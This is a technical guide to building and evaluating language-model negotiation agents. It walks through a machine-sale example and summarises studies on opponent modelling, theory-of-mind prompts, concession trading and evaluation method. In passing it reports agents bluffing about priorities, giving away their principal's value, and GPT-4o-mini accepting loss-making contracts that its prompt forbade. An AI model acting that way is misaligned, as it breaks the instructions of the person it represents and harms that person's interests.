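Asha's agent can ask about a specific trade, such as "Would Ben rather have the machine two weeks earlier or a warranty one year longer?" Ben's agent then has to choose, and its answer limits how much one issue can matter relative to the other. A general question like "What matters most to Ben?" makes it easy to reply with a bargaining slogan. Ben's agent can still lie about the trade, but it risks getting a next offer built around the false answer.

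Making several offers at once raises that risk. Asha's agent could propose the two packages in the table together and let Ben's agent choose. A delivery-first Ben gets 0.70 from the package with early delivery and 0.50 from the other, while a warranty-first Ben gets the reverse. If Ben's agent takes the better package for him, its choice gives Asha's agent the same 0.98 bits as a truthful answer. Ben's agent would have to accept a worse contract to mislead her. With Ben's true weights, the early-delivery package is worth 0.65 to him and the other 0.55, so his agent should choose early delivery, which is also better for Asha.

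Negotiators usually make such offers equal in value to themselves, so that they don't mind which one the other side picks. Here, exact equality would weaken the test. With the price fixed, Asha cares three times as much about warranty as about delivery, and so does Ben if he puts warranty first. Two full-price packages that are equally good for her would then be equally good for him, so his agent's choice between them would be arbitrary and the expected information gain would be only 0.31 bits. The builder should have code check that the packages differ clearly under the hypotheses the agent is trying to tell apart.

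Ben's agent could also refuse both packages and ask for the best terms of each. That reply suggests Ben's agent is still bargaining, so Asha's agent shouldn't treat the reply as a statement of Ben's priorities.

Another approach is reciprocal disclosure, where each side reveals some of its priorities in return for some of the other's. Thompson (1991), in *Information Exchange in Negotiation*, found that people who asked for or provided information about priorities judged the other side's interests more accurately and reached better joint agreements. Her participants were people, and language-model agents may respond differently. If Asha's agent discloses first, Ben's agent can tell the fixed-pie lie by claiming to have the same priorities. The software carrying the messages could prevent this by holding both statements until each side has submitted one. Ben's agent could still lie, but it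 would have to guess which lie would work.

Finally, Asha's agent should compare the answers with the offers that follow. If Ben's agent says that warranty matters more but then chooses early delivery over a longer warranty, the choice is better evidence than the answer because it affects what Ben gets. The preference record can mark the answer as contradicted, and the module can give less weight to the next claim from Ben's agent. Asking about an important trade-off before making the related offer helps, because Ben's agent may otherwise adjust its answer to fit the offer.

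### Whether asking helps language-model negotiators

Experiments with language-model negotiators give some indirect evidence about whether asking helps. Cosentino and colleagues gave their agents the ranking that a completely honest answer would have provided, yet it didn't reliably benefit the agent that had it. Asking can't help much if the agent can't use a true answer. Their agents received the ranking without asking for it, though, so the experiment didn't test how asking affects the conversation.

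Xia and colleagues encouraged their agent to ask questions when it was unsure of its partner's intention, but they didn't test the questions separately from the list of intentions in its prompt.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of asking. A builder can measure it by running the same trial negotiations under three conditions: the agent can't ask questions, can ask them, or is given the other side's true ranking at the start. All three should have the same limit on rounds, so that questions use up time the agent could have spent on offers, and each should be run with both honest and misleading counterparts. If the agent does better with the true ranking than with questions, it is asking poor questions or getting poor answers. If even the true ranking doesn't help, the agent isn't using what it knows.

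## Making the agent act on its estimate

Asha's agent can correctly infer that Ben cares most about delivery and still get her a poor deal. It may leave this estimate out when it predicts what Ben's agent will do, or predict correctly and then make the offer it would have made anyway. It may also act on the estimate by giving Ben early delivery without asking for anything in return. Researchers have tried to fix this with reminders, extra reasoning steps and fixed templates. These have improved predictions more reliably than the terms an agent gets for its principal.

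### Reminding the model of its own answer

*SimpleToM* tests the simplest fix, which is to remind the model of its own answer about what a person knows. In one story, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. To remind the model, the researchers put the first question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking one of the other two. The table shows accuracy without the reminder, then with it. Guessing would score 50%.

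| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% → 12.2% | 29.1% → 53.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% → 61.1% | 16.7% → 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 38.5% → 59.8% | 54.6% → 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% → 82.8% | 15.3% → 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% → 89.5% | 10.0% → 25.8% |
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% → 90.1% | 19.5% → 54.0% |
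| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% → 93.5% | 9.6% → 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% → 96.9% | 24.9% → 84.1% |

All eight models predicted behaviour better with the reminder. GPT-3.5 gained least, probably because most of its answers about what the character knew were wrong, and the reminder repeated them. The reminder helped less reliably on the third question, where only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up well above chance and Llama 3.1 8B lost half its accuracy.

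A general instruction helped much less. When the system prompt told GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to consider everyone's mental state, their accuracy on behaviour changed by between −2.2 and +6.3 points. Adding a hint to think about what each person is aware of raised it by 19 to 25 points. The hint also improved step-by-step reasoning. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Without the hint, GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, and never considered that the neighbour couldn't know about it. With the hint added to the step-by-step prompt, all three models predicted behaviour correctly in 87% to 93% of cases.

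The hint works partly because it points to the mental state that decides the answer, which is always the character's ignorance of one fact. Nobody can write that hint in advance for a negotiation, because the deciding fact may be Ben's deadline, his walk-away point or something else. The researchers call such fixes fragile. All eight models tested date from 2023 and 2024, though a 2026 test tried reminders on other models.

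For the sale, the scaffold can copy the relevant entry from the preference record into the prompt just before the model predicts a reply. The entry might show that Ben's agent refused delivery in six weeks even with a discount. This takes almost no extra work, but it helps only with the prediction, and Asha's agent still has to choose an offer.

### Writing down mental states before each message

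In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested agents that write themselves a note before each message. The model is first prompted to describe its own mental state and what it believes about its partner's, including goals, intentions and emotions. It then receives this description with the conversation in a second prompt and writes the next message. The method needs no training, but it doubles the number of model calls.

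They ran it in Sotopia, the simulated social environment that Xia and colleagues also used. The table shows how well agents achieved their goals, from 0 to 10, first without the written mental states and then with them. The hard set has 14 scenarios, each played by five pairs of characters.

| Model | Goal score, hard set | Goal score, all 90 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.96 → 5.27 | 5.25 → 5.93 |
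| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.26 → 5.86 | 7.26 → 7.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.22 → 4.80 | 6.11 → 6.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 6.24 → 6.67 | Not reported |

Every score rose, although Qwen2.5-7B hardly improved on the full set. A language model, GPT-5-mini, assigned the scores after reading each conversation. Its goal scores varied by about 0.13 between repeated runs, and most of the gains were larger than that. Three other language models ranked the methods similarly. But none of these judges had a pay-off sheet, so a friendly conversation could look more successful than it was. On the hard set, GPT-5-mini's scores for the relationship between the characters, on a scale from −5 to 5, rose by more than the goal scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 0.58 to 2.17.

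Both agents in each conversation used the method, and the published scores average the two agents' results. The scores therefore don't show whether Asha would gain if only her agent wrote down mental states.

In a second experiment, Hwang and colleagues paired an agent that wrote down mental states with untrained partners that apparently did not, and had the two swap roles. With Qwen2.5-7B on both sides, the two agents' average goal score on the hard set was 5.27, almost the same as when neither used the method. The agent using it scored 4.35, which implies that its partner scored 6.19. With Qwen2.5-3B on both sides, the figures were 3.85 and 5.77. Hwang and colleagues ran this experiment to test a trained version of their agent and don't comment on the gap. The result rests on one judge and small models, but it suggests that reasoning about the partner's state of mind mostly helped the partner.

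### A prompt about the seller's limit

A different prompt did help the side that used it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) gave it only to the buyer. Before each move, the buyer has to write down the lowest price the seller would probably accept, how flexible the seller seems, and how the next offer might affect the seller's reply.

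MERIT, the measure used to score the results, combines the buyer's saving compared with its budget, the drop from the seller's first asking price, and how closely the purchase matches what the buyer originally wanted. The maximum score is 3, and a failed negotiation scores 0. The seller was Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Buyer | One product | Choice of several products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.120 → 1.636 | 1.045 → 1.572 |
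| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.708 → 1.832 | 1.638 → 1.774 |

GPT-4o's gain is large, but a buyer can score well on this measure just by closing a deal. In one example, a camera costs the seller $400, the buyer's budget is $500 and the seller first asks for $550. A buyer that pays its entire budget still scores 1.40. GPT-4o's average without the prompt was below 1.40, so part of its improvement could come from fewer failed negotiations.

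Oh and colleagues provide better evidence for a related prompt. It gives the buyer the scoring formula and tells it to estimate the seller's cost and calculate what each price would be worth. They tested the prompt on newer models, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller, and reported the buyer's profit in dollars, which is the budget minus the price paid, or 0 if there was no deal. They also tested a program that ignores the seller's behaviour, starts at half the buyer's budget and raises its offer in equal steps.

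| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with formula | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5 | 30.7 | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.4 | 24.1 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 40.6 |

The buyers closed at least 99% of deals with either prompt, so the formula got them better prices without losing them deals. With the fixed schedule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed only 67% of its deals but earned twice as much on average as it did with the formula. A builder should include a schedule like this in any comparison, because a counterpart model that can't beat it isn't worth using.

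These prompts have the agent estimate the other party's limit, which matters most when the two are haggling over a price. A buyer that knows the lowest price the seller will accept should aim just above it. When there are several issues, an agent that knows what the other side wants still has to decide what to ask for in exchange.

### Telling the seller what the buyer wants

Cosentino and colleagues tested this decision in a car sale with ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, car model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. They drew new preference weights for every run and ran 100 negotiations per condition with Qwen3-235B on both sides. In some conditions, an agent's prompt also included a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. In the same prompt, they instructed the agent to use the critical items as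 leverage, never to concede anything without getting something in return, and to leave the other side just enough to accept.

The table shows each side's average value, where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is that side's ideal outcome.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
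| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's value rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. The list did not visibly help the seller, even though the prompt explained how to profit from it.

The averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If failed negotiations count as 0, giving the seller the list lowers its average from 0.39 to 0.31 and barely changes the buyer's, from 0.57 to 0.56. The extra failures could be due to chance, but a builder should count them in any such comparison.

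Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Informing the seller again raised the buyer's value, this time by 0.070, while the seller's value fell by 0.016, which is well within the noise.

The agents had understood the list. Halfway through the negotiation, more than 70% of the preferences that informed Qwen buyers attributed to the seller were among the seller's five most important and in the right direction. In one run, the buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service. Informed sellers took longer to mention the buyer's priorities, but they too were far more accurate than uninformed sellers.

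The two roles differed in how they acted on their beliefs. Sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted. Qwen buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted, although DeepSeek buyers were accommodating too. When the two Qwen agents preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases. The sellers didn't receive a higher price in return. On car model and interior, the average final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way and deals where the buyer did.

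The opening price had more influence than any of these preferences. Across 123 sedan sales, the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Oh and colleagues found a similar effect with Gemini 1.5 Pro as a camera buyer. It paid $445 on average when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when the buyer made the first offer. Going first didn't help the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. *LLM Rationalis?* also reports that models tend to reach outcomes that favour one role regardless of the scenario.

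The prompt may have made the sellers more accommodating, because it told every agent that making a deal is important and that any deal above its walk-away point is better than none. The buyers had the same instruction and conceded less, so it can't be the whole explanation. But a model that associates selling with customer service may give the instruction more weight when it plays the seller. A builder can test this by removing the instruction or by having the agent play the other role.

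### Paid and unpaid concessions

Suppose Asha's and Ben's agents have provisionally agreed to meet halfway on every issue, and Asha's agent then learns that Ben cares most about delivery. It can offer him early delivery without asking for anything in return, or it can offer early delivery on condition that Ben pays full price.

| Deal | Asha | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every issue in the middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
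| Early delivery, nothing in return | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Early delivery in return for full price | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.40 |

Both offers are based on the same correct belief about Ben. When Asha concedes without getting anything in return, she ends up 0.05 worse off and Ben 0.25 better off, much as the informed sellers' concessions helped the buyers. The offer in which she gets something in return leaves both of them better off than the even split.

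Asha's agent also has to ask for the full price at the right time. If it offers early delivery and full price together, the deal would raise Ben's value from 0.50 to 0.65, so his agent has a reason to accept. If it concedes early delivery first and then asks for full price, Ben's value would fall from 0.75 to 0.65, so his agent has a reason to refuse, even though the final contract would be the same. Asha's agent therefore has to make the full price a condition of early delivery from the start, for example by writing "We can ship this month at the full price."

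Cosentino and colleagues checked how often agents got something in return for a concession by comparing each offer with the same agent's previous one. They counted a concession whenever the new offer moved a term in the direction the agent thought the other side wanted. They measured the agent's own gain as the average movement, in its preferred direction, on the terms it weighted most heavily. An agent that trades well would gain whenever it concedes, but the Qwen agents' gain was usually near zero or negative, and the side with the list tended to get the least in return. DeepSeek buyers did slightly better, with a small gain when only the seller was informed.

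This measure counts how far a term moves but not how much it matters. If a builder applied it to all three issues in the sale, the paid concession would score zero, because price moves half the range in Asha's favour and delivery moves half the range against her. A simpler measure is the change in Asha's total value, which is +0.25 for the paid concession and −0.05 for the unpaid one. Code can log this figure for every offer. A series of small negative changes with no positive ones suggests that the agent is giving things away.

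A single offer can be misleading, though. An agent that gives up 0.05 now may get 0.30 back in the next message, so the builder should also add up the changes over several turns.

### Requiring a trade in every offer

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force agents to ask for something in return. Before each message, both agents had to name a term to concede and explain why they would lose little by conceding it, name a term to demand, and complete the sentence "I'll give them ___ IF they give me ___". If no trade made sense, they could say so. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, including the distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract.

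| Condition | Buyer | Seller | Distance | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, no plan | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
| Uninformed, with plan | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Informed, no plan | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Informed, with plan | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

The plan did not make the deals more efficient, whether or not the agents knew each other's priorities. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. That could be chance, since the share in the same uninformed condition also varied between experiments, from 13% in the first to 5% in this one. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain in efficiency either, and its share of negotiations without a deal rose only from 11% to 13%.

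In one conversation, the buyer offered to set the down payment at 15% in exchange for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied by offering to include the accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each trade was sensible, but the second undid the first. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that agents can state a trade but don't coordinate trades over several turns.

The template also leaves the agent to judge what matters little to it but a lot to the other side. The agents saw preferences in three broad groups and had no tool for calculating what an offer was worth. A plan that gives up something important for something minor would still satisfy the template. The experiment therefore doesn't show that trade plans fail when code checks their value.

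### When the aim is joint benefit

The informed agents reached deals that were better for the two sides combined. When both Qwen agents knew each other's priorities, the distance to an efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053, and with DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 0.109 to 0.074. Each drop is at least about three times its standard error. A company whose departments used these agents to negotiate with each other might be content with this, whichever department gained more.

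Even by that standard, conceding without getting anything in return is worse than trading. In the sale, giving Ben early delivery raises the total from 1.00 to 1.20. Getting Asha the full price as well raises it to 1.40, because price matters three times as much to her as to Ben. An agent that only accommodates the other side misses the gain from its own principal's half of the trade. To maximize the total, each agent has to press for what its principal values most.

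The total also doesn't show how the gains are divided. A common alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over walking away. If Asha and Ben would each get 0 without a deal, this solution is full price, early delivery and a warranty two-thirds of the way to Ben's preferred length, which gives each of them 0.70. The products for the even split, the unpaid concession and the paid one are 0.25, 0.34 and 0.49. In the car sales, giving both Qwen agents the lists made the deals more efficient but hardly changed their distance from this solution (0.240 without the lists, 0.228 with them).

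When an agent represents one principal, its instructions determine whether accommodating the other party is a failure. Asha may want to be generous to Ben because she hopes to sell him more machines, and one-off experiments can't show whether generosity would benefit her later. But if she asked for the best terms available, an agent that spends her money to satisfy Ben is not representing her, even if the combined value is high. A gain for the group may not benefit the person whose agent did the modelling, and this includes the higher rate of full agreement reported in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*. The builder should therefore report each side's value separately.

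### Letting code search for the offer

Cosentino and colleagues suggest explicit search over sequences of offers as one way forward, but they didn't test it. The simplest version searches for a single package. Suppose Asha's agent has estimated Ben's weights correctly and thinks he will accept anything worth at least 0.6 to him. To leave room for error, it aims to give him 0.65. Code can then find the best offer as follows:

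1. Divide Asha's weight on each issue by Ben's estimated weight. This gives 3 for price, 1 for warranty and 0.2 for delivery.
2. Start from the deal in which Ben gets everything he wants, which is worth 1 to him and 0 to Asha.
3. Move the issues towards Asha in order, highest ratio first, and stop when Ben's value reaches 0.65. Moving price all the way leaves him with 0.80, and moving the warranty halfway brings him down to 0.65.
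4. Give the package to the language model, which writes the message.

The result is full price, early delivery and a middling warranty, which is the paid concession from the table. The package includes both a concession and a demand, so the agent never has to choose between them. The shortcut works because each side's value is a weighted sum across the issues. If the issues interact, code can instead score every combination, since three issues with 11 settings each give only 1,331.

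The search can't correct a bad estimate. If the agent projects Asha's weights onto Ben, all three ratios equal 1 and the search has no basis for trading one issue for another. Other errors do less harm. If a bluff leads the agent to swap the warranty and delivery weights in its estimate of Ben, it still demands full price and concedes early delivery, but it gives Ben more of the warranty than necessary. Asha gets 0.69 instead of 0.75, and Ben gets 0.71.

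Overconfidence is more dangerous. Suppose the agent treats the delivery-first hypothesis as certain, with weights of 0.6 for delivery and 0.2 each for price and warranty, and leaves no margin. The search then proposes full price, early delivery and a short warranty, which would be worth 0.90 to Asha and appears to be worth exactly 0.6 to Ben. It is actually worth 0.5 to him, so he would refuse. Because a search always looks for the deal that the other side will only just accept, it tends to pick offers whose value to the other side the agent has overestimated. The agent should use weights averaged over all its hypotheses, keep a margin, and treat a refusal as new evidence.

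A search over sequences would also consider what happens after each offer. For example, opening prices have a lot of influence, so Asha's agent could compare several by simulating how Ben's agent might reply to each.

Hwang and colleagues used this kind of look-ahead to train their agent. At each chosen point in a conversation, the model wrote two descriptions of the mental states and two possible messages for each. Another model played the partner for up to four more turns, and a third scored the results. They kept the messages that led to the highest average score for the two sides and trained the model on them. On the hard scenarios, the goal score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5.86 with prompting alone to 6.32 after training. Against an untrained partner of the same size, however, the agent's own score barely changed, from 4.35 with prompting alone to 4.34, while the average for both sides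 rose from 5.27 to 5.41.

The look-ahead selected for the average of both parties' values, so a gain for the partner counted as much as a gain for the agent. If Asha wants the best terms for herself, the search has to score the simulated outcomes by their value to her and use their value to Ben only to judge whether he would accept.

An agent could run the same look-ahead during a negotiation without any training. Simulating four turns for each of four candidate messages would add about 16 messages and four evaluations to every real message. The larger problem is that the simulated Ben may not behave like the real one. If the model playing him concedes as readily as the sellers in the car experiment did, the search will recommend demands that his actual agent refuses. Before relying on the simulated replies, the builder should compare them with real ones from trial negotiations.

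### Finding where the value is lost

A builder who is deciding between a better estimate and a better search can measure which one is costing Asha more. Zhang and colleagues extend their test with correct probabilities by adding a condition that reveals the counterpart's actual reservation price, urgency and stance to the agent. The agent's shortfall from the best possible strategy then splits into three parts:

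Total shortfall = inference + uncertainty + control

Inference is the gain from replacing the agent's beliefs about the counterpart with the correct probabilities. Uncertainty is the further gain from telling the agent the truth about the counterpart. Control is the gap that remains between the fully informed agent and the best strategy. Any of the three can be negative, since an agent may do worse with better information.

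Suppose that in the sale, Ben's reservation value is 0.6 and the best deal he would accept is worth 0.80 to Asha. In this invented example, she averages 0.55 when her agent relies on its own estimate, 0.58 when it has the correct probabilities and 0.60 when it can read Ben's private sheet. Inference therefore accounts for 0.03 of her shortfall, uncertainty for 0.02 and control for 0.20. With results like these, the builder should leave the opponent-modelling module unchanged and let code choose the offers.

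## Testing whether the gain survives outside the benchmark

Suppose the builder has found the weak point in Asha's agent and fixed it, and her average value in the trial negotiations has gone up. The trials used one model, one set of issues and one kind of counterpart, and the gain may depend on any of these. To find out, the builder freezes the scaffold's prompts and code and compares the agent with a plain agent that lacks the scaffold, in this order:

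1. Move both agents to a newer model.
2. Give the plain agent as much computation as the scaffolded one.
3. Reword the task and change the preferences behind it.
4. Replace the counterpart with another model, a person or a bluffer.
5. Score the contracts by what they are worth to the principal.

Each check measures the difference in score between the agent with the scaffold and the agent without it. If a newer model raises Asha's value from 0.60 to 0.70 with the scaffold and from 0.50 to 0.70 without it, the scaffold no longer helps, even though the scaffolded agent's score went up.

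### How many runs a comparison needs

An agent's results vary from run to run, so a small difference between two agents may be luck. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the parties agree, this formula gives the number of runs each agent needs:

Runs per agent = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two agreement rates the builder wants to tell apart. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the agents are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the assumed size (80% power). The table applies the formula to agreement rates from Konishi and colleagues' sports park experiment.

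| Comparison | Agreement rates | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| No module or full method, all parties use it | 0.37 and 0.62 | 59 |
| No module or full method, one party uses it | 0.37 and 0.46 | about 470 |
| Offers only or offers and statements, all parties use it | 0.56 and 0.62 | about 1,050 |
| Offers only or offers and statements, one party uses it | 0.45 and 0.46 | about 39,000 |

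Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations per method, which was enough to compare the full method with no module. Telling 0.56 from 0.62 would take twice as many, and telling 0.45 from 0.46 would take about 39,000. A builder can usually ignore a gain that takes that many runs to detect.

Measuring value takes fewer runs than measuring a yes-or-no outcome. If Asha's value has a standard deviation of *σ* between runs, detecting a gain of *δ* takes 15.7*σ*²/*δ*² runs per agent. If *σ* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.05, that is 141 runs.

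Repeating one scenario many times shows only whether the scaffold helps in that scenario. Suppose the true gain varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the builder runs each agent *m* times in each of *S* scenarios. The standard error of the average gain is then:

Standard error = √(*τ*²/*S* + 2*σ*²/(*S* × *m*))

With a *τ* of 0.05 and a *σ* of 0.15, the standard error is 0.051 for 500 runs of a single scenario and 0.011 if the builder spreads those runs over 100 scenarios.

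Testing many models also produces false alarms. If a scaffold does nothing and the builder tries it on 12 models, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain at the 5% level is 46%. The builder should rerun the test before trusting any surprising gain.

### A newer model with the same scaffold

Zhu and colleagues gave models of very different strength the same scaffold: a private record of the negotiation and a planning prompt. The table shows the share of the highest possible joint surplus that each model reached in the job negotiation when it played both sides. The last column shows how much of the shortfall the scaffold removed.

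| Model | Plain | With scaffold | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | 46% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 25% |

The two models that did best alone gained least from the scaffold, even as a share of the points they had left to gain. With 20 negotiations per model, though, their gains of one or two points could be chance. Adding the scaffold to GPT-4.1 raised the score by nine points, while replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 without the scaffold raised it by 15.5. A builder who had tuned the scaffold on GPT-4.1 and then switched to GPT-5 would have lost nearly all of the scaffold's benefit. But Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, gained ten points, so this pattern may not apply to other strong models.

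*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Liang and Xu, gives broader evidence on how much a stronger model helps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba without a perspective-taking scaffold. A seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment within ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. In the main experiment, each model played both sides.

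| Models | Possible surplus captured | After charging for delay | Contracts that lose money for a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Mid-range | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |

The flagship models captured about eight points more surplus than the older ones but took longer to agree, and their advantage disappears when delay is penalized. Liang and Xu treat this penalty as a stress test because a round between two agents takes only seconds.

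Nearly all the loss-making contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study without built-in reasoning. GPT-4o-mini agreed to such contracts in 36.2% of its negotiations, although its prompt prohibited them. If a scaffold is tested on GPT-4o-mini, much of its gain could come from preventing these mistakes. That part of the gain would mostly disappear on a newer model, which would rarely make them. A few lines of code that reject any loss-making contract would also prevent them, without inferring what the other party wants.

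A stronger model can also win its principal a larger share. Against a GPT-5-mini buyer, a GPT-5-mini seller kept 58.1% of the surplus and a GPT-5.2 seller kept 64.8%. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, they kept 47.7% and 62.1%. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, sellers gained nothing measurable from a correct list of the buyer's priorities. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither tested a scaffold against a stronger model for the same principal. But on this evidence, changing the model looks at least as promising as adding a scaffold for improving Asha's terms, so the builder should include a newer model without a scaffold in every comparison.

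### Four benchmarks and three small models

Models of similar size can respond to the same prompt in opposite ways. Saxena and colleagues tested theory-of-mind prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-oss-20B. They used SimpleToM, Hi-ToM, OpenToM (whose stories give several characters different knowledge and tastes) and DynToM (which follows two characters' mental states through five scenes). The table shows accuracy with a direct question, then with the best prompt. "Scratchpad" means an instruction to track beliefs, emotions and intentions, except on DynToM, where it means a table that the model fills in.

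| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 51.5 → 65.5 (reminder) | 69.4 → 77.0 (reminder) | 57.6 → 64.1 (reminder) |
| Hi-ToM | 41.4 → 47.5 (SymbolicToM) | 40.7 → 43.8 (scratchpad) | 32.6 → 34.8 (scratchpad) |
| OpenToM | 42.5 → 48.8 (SymbolicToM) | 40.5 → 45.6 (SimToM) | 35.6 → 35.8 (scratchpad) |
| DynToM | 19.7 → 24.5 (step by step) | 35.7 → 38.4 (scratchpad) | 13.0 → 14.4 (step by step) |

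The best prompt gained between 0.2 and 14 points. Reminders came first in three of the 12 pairs of model and benchmark, SymbolicToM in two and SimToM in one. These counts don't compare the methods fairly, because Saxena and colleagues tried reminders only on SimpleToM, and SimToM and SymbolicToM only on Hi-ToM and OpenToM. The gains are also slightly inflated, because picking the best of several prompts after seeing the scores favours lucky ones. A builder can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of negotiations and measuring its gain on another.

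SymbolicToM raised Llama's accuracy by about six points on both Hi-ToM and OpenToM but lowered GPT-oss's by about seven on both, so testing the scaffold only on Llama would have missed the drop on GPT-oss.

The SimToM and SymbolicToM results apply to weaker forms of those methods. The SimToM version leaves the full story in the prompt and already includes the question in the request for notes. The SymbolicToM version has no software to maintain the graphs, so the model writes the list of beliefs itself. The model also sees the whole story when it answers.

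The reminder, which puts the model's own answer about what a character knows back into the prompt, improved predictions of behaviour the most. The table compares it with asking the question directly and with showing the model one answered example from a similar story.

| Model and question | Direct | With reminder | With answered example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, what the character will do | 28.9% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
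| Qwen, what the character will do | 50.7% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| GPT-oss, what the character will do | 69.6% | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama, whether it was reasonable | 26.2% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, whether it was reasonable | 74.0% | 85.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-oss, whether it was reasonable | 3.1% | 17.6% | 26.8% |

The answered example helped all three models predict behaviour, but it cut Llama's accuracy on judgments by nearly half and Qwen's by almost 29 points. The example always answered a question about behaviour, which may be why it helped with those questions and misled the models on other questions. A change that helps Asha's agent predict Ben's next message could make the agent worse at judging whether his last offer was sincere, so the builder has to score the two tasks separately.

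On DynToM, Saxena and colleagues also gave the models a correct table of one character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in every scene. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss, which is about what guessing would score. Most of DynToM's difficulty for these models therefore comes from reasoning about how the states change rather than from recording them.

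Briefly training the models on answered questions at test time added 1.3 to 5.5 points to the reminder's result on SimpleToM. These figures all come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and larger models may respond differently.

### Equal computation

A scaffold with a record and a planning step makes three model calls for every one a plain agent makes. Some of its gain could come from the extra text the model writes before it answers, whatever the text is about. Zhu and colleagues compared their scaffold with agents that made fewer calls, so their results can't separate the effect of writing more text from the effect of keeping a record and planning.

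The baseline can also be weaker than its name suggests. Saxena and colleagues picked each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options. They seem to have done this immediately after the step-by-step prompt, which would leave the model no chance to write any reasoning, whereas the SimToM and SymbolicToM prompts had it write notes first. So the fact that those two methods often beat step-by-step prompting is weak evidence for them.

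There are several ways to give a plain agent the same computation:

- Raise its reasoning effort, a setting on many models that controls how long they think before answering.
- Have it draft several replies and pick one.
- Have it write notes of the same length about something other than the counterpart, such as Asha's own priorities.

The clearest test of a counterpart model is to replace its notes with notes about someone else. If an agent dealing with Ben does as well with notes about Asha's priorities as with notes about Ben's, its gain came from paying more attention to the task, not from what it inferred about Ben. Wilf and colleagues ran a control of this kind for SimToM, and the control did worse than asking the question directly.

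When Liang and Xu increased GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, the agents reached agreements faster, but there was no detectable change in how much surplus they captured or how they divided it. GPT-5.2 already captured about 98% of the surplus, so this is weak evidence about models with more to gain.

The builder should match total tokens as well as the number of calls, because a scaffold's notes make every later prompt longer.

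### Reworded tasks and changed preferences

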